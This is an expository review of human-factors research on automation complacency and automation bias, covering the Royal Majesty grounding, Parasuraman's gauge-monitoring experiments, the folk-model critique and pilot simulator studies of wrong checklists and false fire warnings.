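# Automation bias and automation complacency in human-factors research, and what they imply for approving AI-generated experiments and code

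## What complacency and automation bias mean

Automation complacency and automation bias are two patterns of error among people who work with machines that are usually right. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Automation bias means using the output of an automated aid as a shortcut, in place of seeking and weighing other information. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began to measure both effects in the early 1990s, mostly with students at simplified cockpit displays and airline pilots in simulators. Their findings now bear on a much larger group, which includes programmers who approve AI-written code and researchers who approve AI-run experiments.

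Researchers first studied complacency in supervisory control, where a machine performs a task while a person watches it and steps in when it fails. An airline crew does this for hours at a time while the autopilot flies the aircraft. Researchers first studied automation bias in people using decision aids, which alert a person to events or recommend what to do but leave the decision to the person. Examples include a fire warning in a cockpit and a program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray. An autopilot that goes wrong directly steers the aircraft off course, whereas a wrong recommendation does harm only if a person follows it. Many jobs, including flying a modern aircraft, involve both supervisory control and decision aids.

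### Complacency, from accident reports to a working definition

Accident investigators used the term "complacency" before psychologists did. In 1976 NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential incident reports from pilots and controllers, defined it for the analysts who sort those reports. Complacency was self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. This definition combines a feeling, a belief and a lapse of attention. An analyst reading a pilot's report can at best identify the lapse, and has to guess the feeling and the belief from it. It is then easy to reason in a circle by using that guess to explain the lapse.

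Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, questioned the term in a 1981 conference paper titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" The aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes a definition from that paper in *Complacency*, its discussion of the concept. According to this definition, experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency, which then makes crews hurry through checklists, neglect their instruments and take shortcuts. This means that a crew's competence can make it complacent, and that almost any slip can count as a result of complacency. Wiener called for experiments that would give the term a concrete meaning.

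The complaint persists in SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, which reports the view that complacency is a "folk model", an explanation that replaces one broad term with another instead of breaking it down into more specific ones. Saying that a crew missed a warning because it was complacent may add nothing to saying that it missed the warning.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) draws a working definition from the experimental literature that avoids much of that objection. Under this definition, complacency occurs when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and the system's performance visibly suffers as a result, usually because the person misses a malfunction or reacts late. The definition no longer includes self-satisfaction.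 An experimenter can assign the monitoring task, count how often people look at the relevant display, and record which failures they catch.

The definition is useful only if someone states beforehand how much checking the situation calls for. If "enough monitoring" just means "enough to have caught the failure that happened", every missed failure proves complacency and the reasoning is circular again.

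### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, social psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, introduced the concept of automation bias in a 1996 book chapter, "Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids: Made for Each Other?" They described it as the use of automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and usually gives the right answer. People adopt the rule "do what the computer recommends" because it works very well when the computer is right 99 times in 100, but following it also means accepting the one recommendation that is wrong.

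Researchers have proposed three causes of automation bias. People tend to save mental effort, and reading one recommendation takes less of it than comparing five instruments. They also treat the machine as an authority, believing that it has better data or analyzes it better than they can. And they share responsibility with it, much as members of a group each work less hard when the whole group is answerable for the result. These causes suggest different remedies. If the main cause is effort, checks that take less effort should help. If it is authority, people need to see the aid fail. If it is shared responsibility, making one person answerable for the decision ought to reduce the bias. The definition of automation bias doesn't specify which cause is at work in a given case, and more than one may be.

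Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which Skitka calls omission and commission errors in *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of this research. People make an omission error when they fail to respond to a problem because the automation did not alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong automated directive, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it.

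A car navigation aid can lead to both omission and commission errors. A driver makes an omission error by missing a motorway exit because the aid didn't announce it, despite passing a large sign naming the destination. If the aid directs the driver to turn left into a one-way street from the wrong end and the driver does so, that is a commission error.

The wrong turn could have happened in several ways, though. The driver may never have looked at the no-entry sign. The driver may have seen it, assumed that the aid had newer information, and turned anyway. Researchers call this discounting, which means noticing evidence against the automation but giving it too little weight. Or the driver may have looked at the sign without taking in its meaning, which is known as looking but not seeing. A passenger in the back seat couldn't tell these cases apart, but the difference matters because a bigger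 sign might help a driver who never looked and would do little for one who read the sign and overruled it.

Omission and commission errors also differ in how easily one can attribute them to the aid. Drivers without a navigation aid miss exits too, so to show that the aid causes omissions, an experimenter has to compare people who have it with people who face the same events without it. Skitka points out that commission errors allow no such comparison, because people without the aid have no wrong directive to follow. A count of commission errors therefore measures how often people follow bad advice, but not whether they would have decided better without any advice.

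### How the terms overlap, and what they exclude

Complacency is a way of attending that can lead to either omission or commission errors, depending on how the automation fails, so complacency and automation bias don't map one-to-one onto the two kinds of error. Suppose a driver has stopped reading road signs because the navigation aid has been right all week. If the aid gives no instruction at the exit and the driver misses it, that is an omission error. If the aid recommends going the wrong way down a one-way street and the driver does so, that is a commission error. A driver can also make a commission error without being complacent, by reading every sign but discounting the one that matters and following the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention at the centre of both.

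Complacency and automation bias are distinct from trust, which is an attitude that can influence conduct without determining it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, count trust among the feelings and attitudes on which misuse of automation may depend. A nurse who distrusts an infusion pump may still not look at it for an hour because six patients need her, while a pilot who trusts the autopilot completely may go on scanning the instruments out of habit. A questionnaire about trust therefore measures neither complacency nor automation bias, although high trust may well make both more likely.

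The decline of vigilance over time is another separate phenomenon, and it was discovered earlier. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half hour. The task was dull but involved no automation. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who misses a failure late in a long, uneventful watch may be showing only the effect Mackworth found.

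The hardest line to draw is the one between complacency and justified reliance. Checking takes time, and a reliable machine rarely repays it. Write *p* for the probability that an output is wrong, *L* for the loss if the error gets through, and *c* for the cost of a check, and assume for simplicity that a check always finds the error. Checking then pays on average when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that one output in a thousand is wrong, that an uncaught error takes five hours to repair, and that a check takes two minutes. Each check then saves an average of 18 seconds of repair time, much less than the time it takes. A person who skips these checks will eventually let an error through, but skipping them is still reasonable. If a repair took more than 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, skipping the check would be a mistake, even if the machine were just as reliable. A normative model states how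 much checking a well-calibrated person would do. Without one, we can't tell whether a missed error reflects complacency.

Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review classifies how people deal with automation as use, misuse, disuse or abuse. In this scheme, complacency and automation bias are both forms of misuse. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would help, and false alarms commonly cause it.

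Even a good alarm can invite disuse when faults are rare. An alarm might catch 99% of faults and go off falsely in only 1% of normal cases. If one case in a thousand has a fault, then out of 100,000 cases it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding to the rarity of real faults. Parasuraman and Riley say designers often leave out this rarity when they decide how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer faults.

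Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever remains. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. So although "complacency" and "bias" sound like faults in a person, the design of the job may be at fault.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

One shipping accident illustrates nearly all of this and shows why researchers needed more than accident reports. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from there. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

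The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the GPS receiver's antenna cable had separated enough to cut off the signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on a screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to recognise the receiver's "invalid data" signal, so it kept steering by the estimate. A separate alarm for bad positions also stayed silent because it compared the receiver's dead reckoning with the autopilot's own, and both used the same compass and speed log. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every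 hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots repeated its error. Nobody noticed the drift for more than 34 hours.

Missing the switch to dead reckoning was an omission error. The second officer's conduct on the last watch looks more like discounting contrary evidence. He did not find a buoy he expected but told the master that he had seen it, and he took no action when lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights and then blue and white water ahead. He testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

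Investigators could establish the sequence of failures from the ship's records and equipment tests, and the lookouts' testimony showed which warnings reached the bridge. The NTSB could also judge the officers by a standard that predated the accident, the seaman's practice of taking a position from at least two independent sources, so its finding of deficient monitoring does not depend on hindsight alone.

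It is much less certain what the officers paid attention to and believed. The NTSB wrote that they "may have believed" cross-checks were unnecessary after the GPS had worked well for three and a half years. Nobody recorded how often they looked at the receiver, and their own accounts are a poor substitute. The chief officer testified that at 17:00 and 18:00 he compared the GPS with Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, and found the two about a mile apart. But after more than a day of drift, the gap should have been far wider. The Loran-C showed the ship's true position at the shoal, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been making deliberate cross-checks.

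One voyage also can't show how much each cause contributed. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists the officers' "overreliance" along with poor training, deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line adds that the company had bought none of the manufacturer's training, and that only the chief officer had been among the crew who received an orientation when the ship entered service. Margareta Lützhöft and Sidney Dekker's *On Your Watch: Automation on the Bridge* (2002) examines the same events to show how automation contributes to the success and failure of navigation, and its proposed remedy is to make automated systems better team players. The known facts are compatible with both the NTSB's emphasis and Lützhöft and Dekker's.

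The grounding also cannot serve as independent confirmation of the laboratory work by Parasuraman and his colleagues and by Mosier and Skitka, because the NTSB cited that work to explain the officers' conduct. To learn whether the officers would have noticed the drift without a convincing electronic map, researchers would have to put comparable crews through the same voyage without one.

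## Watching an automated engine monitor: Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993

In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America built a laboratory version of the situation on the Royal Majesty's bridge, in which people did other work while a mostly reliable machine monitored something for them. The experimenters controlled when the machine failed, so they could count how many failures each person caught. They could also compare these results with those of similar people who spent the same two hours with a machine that behaved differently. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the results as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

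The article covers two experiments with 40 participants in all. The first appears to be the 24-participant experiment that Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy.

### The task

The participants, adults aged 19 to 43, worked at a computer screen with three windows, one for each task, and did two of the tasks by hand. In the tracking window, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circular target in the centre. In the fuel window, they kept two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps that drew from supply tanks. The pumps ran at different rates, and occasionally one stopped working for a minute.

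An automatic system did the third job, watching four engine gauges that showed temperatures and pressures. Each pointer normally wavered around the middle of its scale, but in a malfunction it wavered around a point above or below the middle. When the automation caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. The program then corrected the gauge anyway, apparently without any sign to the participant that there had been a malfunction.

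Sixteen malfunctions occurred at unpredictable times in every ten-minute block. At the high reliability level, the automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) and left two to the person. At the low level, it caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, gives the two levels as 88% and 52%, but the second figure looks like a mistake. No whole number of malfunctions out of 16 rounds to 52%, and NASA researcher Lawrence Prinzel's *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002) also gives 56.25% for the 1993 experiment.

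The main comparison was between constant and variable reliability. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed either high or low, while for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a catastrophic failure.

The experimenters told all the participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel, because the computer would monitor the gauges. They also told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. These instructions conflict somewhat, and someone who hardly looked at the gauges could claim to have followed the first. But the instructions can't explain a difference between the groups, since both groups received the same ones.

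### Why constancy should matter

Parasuraman and his colleagues predicted that people would watch a machine less closely if its reliability never changed, even if that reliability was not very high. One might instead expect people to watch a machine less closely the more reliable it is.

They took the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer's concept of premature cognitive commitment. A person forms an impression of something on first meeting it, when there is no reason to think hard about it. Later encounters of the same kind reinforce the impression, and the person does not reconsider it. Langer thought that routine, repetition and extremes of workload encouraged such commitments, and an automated cockpit has all of these. Someone whose automation behaved the same way in every block would decide early how good it was and stop testing that view, whereas someone whose automation kept changing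 would have less chance to form a fixed view. The researchers therefore expected the two groups to perform similarly at first and then diverge.

Parasuraman and Manzey report that participants detected an average of 33% of automation failures under constant reliability and 82% under variable reliability. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every later block. The variable group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the automation shut down completely, the constant group improved but still did not reach the variable group's level.

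Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several mundane explanations for the constant group's poorer monitoring. Both groups had detected malfunctions at similar, high rates when they practised all three tasks by hand, so the constant group was capable of doing better. The two groups responded equally fast to the failures they did detect, so neither was trading accuracy for speed. The variable group tracked the target and managed the fuel about as well as the constant group, which suggests that its better monitoring did not come from neglecting the manual tasks.

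If the variable group monitored more without doing worse on the other tasks, the constant group had attention to spare and did not use it. But the only evidence that performance on those tasks did not drop is the absence of a significant difference among 24 people. In the report's companion experiment, which used the same tasks, fuel scores varied so much between individuals that a sizeable effect on them was not significant. The variable group's performance may have dropped modestly, with measures too coarse to detect it.

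The same weakness affects a result that surprised the researchers. People detected failures at rates that did not differ significantly between constant 87.5% and constant 56.25% automation. If the experimenters divided the participants evenly, only about six people worked at each constant level. With so few people, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that none exists. When Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the study in 2004, people again monitored constant, highly reliable automation poorly. In a separate 1993 experiment, May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied reliability and found that people detected more failures when it was lower, although they still did worse than people monitoring by hand. So reliability probably does matter, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment was too small to show it.

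The design of the task may also have hidden the difference in reliability from the participants. Someone who missed a failure saw a green light throughout and then a gauge back in its normal place. To that person, the automation had not failed, so a machine that missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes could seem about as good as one that missed two. The published results don't show whether this happened, but it would help explain why people can use a flawed system for months or years without correcting their opinion of it.

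It would be a mistake to conclude that designers should make automation erratic to keep people awake. Write *r* for the automation's reliability and *d* for the share of its failures that the person catches. The share of malfunctions that nobody catches in time is

(1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*).

The variable automation had an average reliability of about 72%, and people caught 82% of its failures (*d*), so about 5% of all malfunctions went undetected. With constant 87.5% reliability and *d* at 33%, about 8% went undetected. The variable group therefore missed fewer malfunctions overall, but the difference was small considering how many more automation failures they caught. If constant automation were 99% reliable and people still caught only a third of its failures, about 0.7% of malfunctions would go undetected. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh worried about such a machine failing completely, because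 detection would then depend entirely on a person who had got out of the habit of checking.

### Competition for attention

In the second experiment of the 1993 article, participants only had to watch the gauges, without a joystick or fuel tanks to manage. They detected close to 100% of the automation's failures, whether its reliability was constant or variable.

So people could see the malfunctions and knew what to do about them. They monitored poorly only when they had other work to do at the same time. The manual tasks seem to have drawn their attention away from the gauges, and constant automation gave them little reason to look back. The manual tasks alone can't explain the missed failures, because the variable group had the same tasks and caught most of the failures. With nothing else on the screen, even someone who trusted the automation completely would probably keep looking at the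 gauges.

The single-task result also helps explain why an earlier study found no complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 university students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours at the US Federal Aviation Administration's medical institute. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs, and the other half had no aid. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, one in the first half hour and one near the end, so it was about 92% reliable.

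The aided students detected about as many of the conflicts that the computer missed as the unaided students did, although Thackray and Touchstone had expected them to come to depend on the computer and miss more. Across 20 students and two failures each, the aided group detected 35 of 40 such conflicts, and the unaided group detected 36 of the same 40. The researchers also roughly measured how actively people were scanning the screen by timing how quickly they noticed when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, an event the aid did not cover. Both groups noticed all of these events, about equally fast, and neither slowed down over the two hours.

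Prinzel reports that Parasuraman and his colleagues attributed Thackray and Touchstone's null result to a short session and to the students having only a monitoring task. Session length does not explain the result, because the session lasted two hours and the gap in the 1993 experiment opened after about 20 minutes. The second explanation fits the single-task result well.

The two studies differ in at least two other ways, though. Thackray and Touchstone told their aided students that catching the computer's misses was an important part of the job, and they suspected that this had kept the students attentive. Parasuraman's team told participants to focus on something else. The two teams also defined a miss very differently. A conflict stayed on Thackray and Touchstone's screen for 90 seconds, and even the unaided students took 14 seconds on average to spot the first one. Under the ten-second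 limit of the gauge task, many of their detections would have counted as misses. The tasks differed in difficulty, so the same limit can't simply be applied to both, but a generous deadline makes it hard to see the effect of looking less often. Thackray and Touchstone's result is therefore good evidence that a person with one job, clear instructions and plenty of time can back up a fairly reliable aid, but weaker evidence against complacency in a busy cockpit.

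### Later experiments

The 1993 experiment left some obvious doubts, and Parasuraman's group spent the following decade on them.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested whether people had missed failures because the gauges were off to one side, away from the tracking task in the middle of the screen. They moved the gauges to the centre and compared constant 87.5% reliability with the alternating schedule. According to Prinzel's summary, people still monitored poorly when reliability was constant and well when it varied.

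Gauges in the centre of the screen are easier to see, but people can still look elsewhere. In 1997, Duley and colleagues went further and superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, so that anyone following the target also had the gauges in view. Monitoring was still poor. People can look at a gauge without noticing what it shows, so where they look is at best an imperfect guide to what they are monitoring. Designers therefore can't count on solving the problem by putting important information where people are already looking.

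Another doubt concerned the number of failures. Real automation doesn't break down several times in ten minutes, and people might put up with a machine that does rather than trust it. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore gave each participant only one failure in a 30-minute session. About half of the participants who had several tasks detected it. More people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

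That decline over time also appeared among people whose only task was simple monitoring, but not among people whose only task was complex monitoring. The decline on the simple task looks like the fall in vigilance that Mackworth had measured 50 years earlier, which could also explain some of the late misses in the group with several tasks. Competition between tasks is clearly one cause of missed failures, but it may not cause every miss in a multi-task experiment.

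If an unchanging routine makes people worse at monitoring automation, interrupting the routine should make them better at it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this by temporarily returning an automated task to the person, either on a schedule set in advance or in response to the person's own performance. Both methods improved monitoring of the automation.

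An experiment in the 1992 report had already tested whether switching between manual and automated work harms performance. Eighteen adults alternated between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated. When they returned to manual control, they did not do significantly worse than before, or than six others who never had a task automated. The experiment also suggested that people do not watch automated tasks closely. The experimenters had built occasional small deviations into these tasks, and when asked afterwards, participants recalled 50% of them in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. They may have noticed more at the time than they could later remember and report.

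Nearly all of this work used people with no professional experience of monitoring, but Singh and colleagues tested pilots in 1998, and Galster and Parasuraman did so in 2001. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from these and other studies that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The pilots were experts at flying, but they could hardly have had much experience of the particular machine's failures.

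Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied experienced air traffic controllers, whose job is roughly the one Thackray and Touchstone's students were imitating. The controllers used an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. They performed better and with less mental effort when the aid worked. But when it failed to point out one particular conflict, more of them missed that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

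The researchers also tracked the controllers' eye movements. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than when working by hand. The eye tracking data are more informative than another count of missed failures, because they show what people did before they missed anything. With the superimposed gauges, though, people missed failures that were right in front of them. It seems that automation can lead people both to look at the raw information less often and to take in less of what they look at.

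### Does the first failure do the most harm?

Participants in the 1993 experiment had many failures to learn from. Before the shutdown, each participant whose automation had constant high reliability encountered 20 failures, and each whose automation had constant low reliability encountered 70. An airline pilot, by contrast, may fly for years before a given system fails once. If people handle an automation failure worst the first time they encounter one, which researchers call the first-failure effect, an average over many failures will understate the danger in practice.

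The idea is plausible, because trust in a machine tends to drop after a malfunction and recover if no others follow, so a person ought to be most alert just after one. Thackray and Touchstone's data seem at first to support this. Aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to detect the first conflict that the computer missed, against 14.1 seconds for the unaided group. For the second conflict the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant.

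But the aided students had hardly become any faster. The gap closed because the unaided students had slowed down by almost ten seconds, which looks much more like fatigue among the unaided students than learning among the aided ones. The aided students also missed more failures the second time, the opposite of what learning would produce. All 20 detected the first failure, but five missed the second. Their slow average on the first failure also came disproportionately from a few very slow responses, and most of them were not badly delayed.

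The gauge experiment also offers little support for a strong first-failure effect. The constant group's detection rate stayed low across blocks despite repeated failures, whereas a strong effect should have produced a recovery. However, people may learn from a failure only if they notice it, and this group missed two in three. Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure study shows that people often miss the first failure, but it included no second failure, so it can't show whether they would have handled the next one better. Parasuraman and Manzey consider the evidence for the effect mixed, which seems right. The effect probably depends on how conspicuous the first failure is and whether anyone finds out about it.

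### Complacency without much sign of trust

Across the literature, people who express more trust in automation monitor it less well, but the link is weak. A link is what we would expect if too much trust explained all of these results, as people commonly assume. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire to measure "complacency potential", a person's general tendency to rely on automation. According to Prinzel, they found only a modest relationship between scores and how poorly people monitored. Bailey and Scerbo reported in 2007 that people with more trust in a system monitored it less effectively.

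Part of the reason may be that people deciding whether to leave a task to a machine consider their own ability and how busy they are, as well as how much they trust the machine. Prinzel's own experiment looked at self-efficacy, in this case people's confidence in their ability to monitor. This confidence reduced the potential for complacency, but it also limited the ways people used automation to manage their workload.

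Whatever the reason for it, the weak link is a problem for the 1993 explanation. Premature cognitive commitment is a state of mind, and the experimenters did not measure it. They varied a condition they expected to produce that state and measured a result they expected to follow from it.

### The folk-model objection

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) make this gap central to a broader criticism in *Human factors and folk models*. They use automation-induced complacency as their main example of an explanation that sounds scientific but isn't. They argue that such "folk models" only relabel what they should break down, which is the criticism SKYbrary reports, that they cannot be proved false, and that people readily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They recommend that researchers spend less effort on uncertain inferences about states of mind and more on describing what people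 do.

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, repeats the charge that Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model is circular. The model connects complacency with biased attention and a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Following a warning John Flach gave in 1995, Dekker argues that a crew's loss of awareness may be the only evidence for the complacency that is supposed to explain it. He is also not persuaded by the defence that such terms are merely operational, defined only by what the experimenter measures. He thinks that people who use these words are making claims about the world, whether they admit it or not.

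Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had replied to Dekker, Hollnagel and their fellow critic David Woods in 2008. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure the disputed concepts through behaviour, physiological signals and questionnaires, with support from computational models. They also insisted that the concepts are distinct from performance, so a measure of mental workload, for example, is not just a measure of how badly someone did. This is the right kind of answer to a charge of circularity, but they set out to defend situation awareness, mental workload and trust, not complacency, which Dekker and Hollnagel had used as their guiding example.

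By the reply's standard, complacency does quite well on falsifiability. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that an aid would make people miss more conflicts, and published the finding that it didn't. Parasuraman's team then made a narrower prediction, about constant automation among competing tasks, which could easily have failed but didn't. It also held up when they moved the gauges and when they cut the number of failures to one. Without those later tests, a critic could fairly say that they had rescued the idea by changing the conditions.

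The charge of relabelling is harder to answer. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 1993 that poorer detection under constant reliability indicated that this condition "induced 'complacency'". The only evidence of complacency in that sentence is the poorer detection. Their title refers to the performance *consequences* of complacency, which implies that complacency and the missed failures are separate, but the experiment had a single measure for both. Deleting the word from the article would lose nothing, because the finding would still be that people doing several things at once catch far fewer of a machine's failures when its reliability never changes. Dekker and Hollnagel would advise stating it that way.

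Metzger and Parasuraman's eye-tracking comes closer to meeting the objection because it measures how often a controller looks at the radar separately from whether the controller misses a conflict, and the first can help explain the second. But a count of looks doesn't show whether the controller looked often enough, and it may be rational to look only rarely at something that rarely goes wrong. In the 1993 experiment, the standard was the variable group's performance. That is a reasonable benchmark for people with the same workload, but it doesn't establish how much monitoring the gauges warranted.

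As for overgeneralisation, the experiments with pilots and controllers extend the finding well beyond students at a desktop simulation, and the single-failure study extends it to rarer failures. They don't extend it to the conditions of most accidents. One failure in half an hour is still far more frequent than one in several years, and participants who know they are in an experiment on automation have some reason to expect it to fail. An investigator who attributes a crash to complacency on the basis of the 1993 result has no eye-tracking or comparison group, and usually has only the missed warning as evidence. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism applies fully to that investigator but only partly to the laboratory studies.

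## Pilots in cockpit simulators: wrong checklists, false fire warnings and icing

The gauge experiments tested whether people notice when a machine working on its own fails. With a decision aid, people may also act on wrong advice. Several research groups studied this by putting trained pilots in flight simulators with aids that were usually right but were set to go wrong at a chosen moment. Pilots are a demanding group to test this on, because they are trained to compare instruments before acting on any one of them.

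### An electronic checklist and the wrong engine

When pilots shut down an engine using a paper checklist, they read each item, look at the relevant switch or instrument and confirm its state. An electronic checklist can do part of this work. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes two versions in a NASA simulator. One required the crew to acknowledge each completed item, while the other sensed when an item was complete and marked it automatically. Twelve crews from a major airline flew a routine four-leg trip to compare both versions with paper.

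Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, examined an engine shutdown in what appears to be the same simulation. The electronic checklist called for shutting down the wrong engine, and 75% of those who used it did so, compared with 25% of those who used a paper checklist.

These percentages are best read as shares of crews. Mosier and colleagues write of crews, and the two pilots in a cockpit make a single decision about an engine, so counting each pilot would double the sample without adding evidence. The percentages therefore rest on very few decisions. If the researchers divided Degani and Palmer's twelve crews evenly among the three checklists, three out of four crews shut down the wrong engine with an electronic checklist, and one out of four did with paper.

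A gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Suppose four of those eight crews would have shut down the wrong engine with either checklist. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight crews into two groups of four, 34 split those four crews at least as unevenly as three to one, so chance would produce such a gap about 49% of the time. If the 75% covers both electronic versions, the comparison is six crews out of eight against one out of four, and chance would still produce a gap that large more than a fifth of the time. The study therefore doesn't show that electronic checklists triple the rate of wrong shutdowns.

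Mosier and colleagues concluded that some checklists discourage crews from gathering information, because a crew can rely on the system state the checklist shows instead of looking at the system itself. They drew the same conclusion about crews who carried out the steps from memory. Those crews have no computer to defer to, so if they also gather less information, deference to the machine can't be the whole explanation. Any procedure that lets people act without checking the system may have a similar effect.

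Paper checklists also have failings, which a simulator event designed around a wrong electronic recommendation would not reveal. Boorman (2001) of Boeing argues in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* that electronic versions reduce or eliminate several kinds of error. His examples of checklist errors in accidents include skipping a line or a whole checklist. An electronic checklist may prevent many small lapses and still make a crew more likely to follow it on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

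### Misloaded settings and a false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick published a more thorough test in 1998. They studied professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew in a part-task simulator, which reproduces some of a pilot's duties without a complete flight deck.

During the flights, the automation misloaded an altitude, a heading and a radio frequency. It gave no warning, so pilots had to notice the wrong settings themselves, and they failed to do so up to 55% of the time. Some of these omission errors are much more serious than others. An aircraft at the wrong altitude may be in the path of another one, whereas a pilot on the wrong frequency will often find out as soon as nobody answers.

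The experimenters also created an opportunity for a commission error. They showed pilots an engine fire warning that the other engine indications did not support, and every pilot shut the engine down.

This may not have been a foolish decision, because the possible losses are so unequal. An airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while a fire that nobody deals with can destroy it. Write *q* for the probability that the fire is real, *F* for the loss from leaving a real fire alone, and *S* for the loss from shutting down a healthy engine. Shutting down is then the better choice when

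*q* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *S*.

If *F* is 100 times as large as *S*, shutting down makes sense whenever the chance of a real fire is above about 1%. A pilot who has only the warning should probably act on it. But these pilots could have checked other instruments in seconds, and the readings could have lowered *q* considerably. So the case for calling the shutdown an error depends more on how the pilots reached the decision than on the decision itself.

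The pilots said afterwards that such a warning alone would not justify shutting down an engine. This is unusually good evidence of a bias, because they failed to meet their own standard. However, they were answering in a quiet debriefing, where caution had no downside, and they may never have used that rule in flight.

### Memories of signs that were not there

When the pilots described the event, 67% falsely remembered at least one sign confirming the fire. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports that it recurred in a 2001 study of air crews. Pilots in both studies used the remembered signs to justify the shutdown.

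Mosier thinks experience makes such false memories more likely, because pilots see what they expect to see. A pilot who has learned that a real engine fire comes with several abnormal readings may fill in the rest after seeing the first. If this happened during the event, the pilot acted on what seemed to be several agreeing signs and later remembered that mistaken perception. This would be an extreme form of looking but not seeing. Or the pilot may have acted on the warning alone and added the other signs later, when asked for a reason.

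Interviews after the flight can't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters for preventing the error. A display that makes disagreement between the instruments obvious might help a pilot who misperceives them, but a pilot who never consulted them needs a reason to look. Experimenters could tell the two apart by freezing the simulator just after the shutdown and asking what each instrument showed, although pilots might still reconstruct part of their answer instead of remembering it.

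Whichever explanation is right, a person's sincere account of having checked is weak evidence that the check took place. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* may not have been lying about his Loran-C comparisons. The same doubt applies to Jacobson and Mosier's 2004 study of incident reports, in which pilots described checking and cross-checking indicators when equipment failed. They may well have done so, but the pilots in the fire study would have written similar reports.

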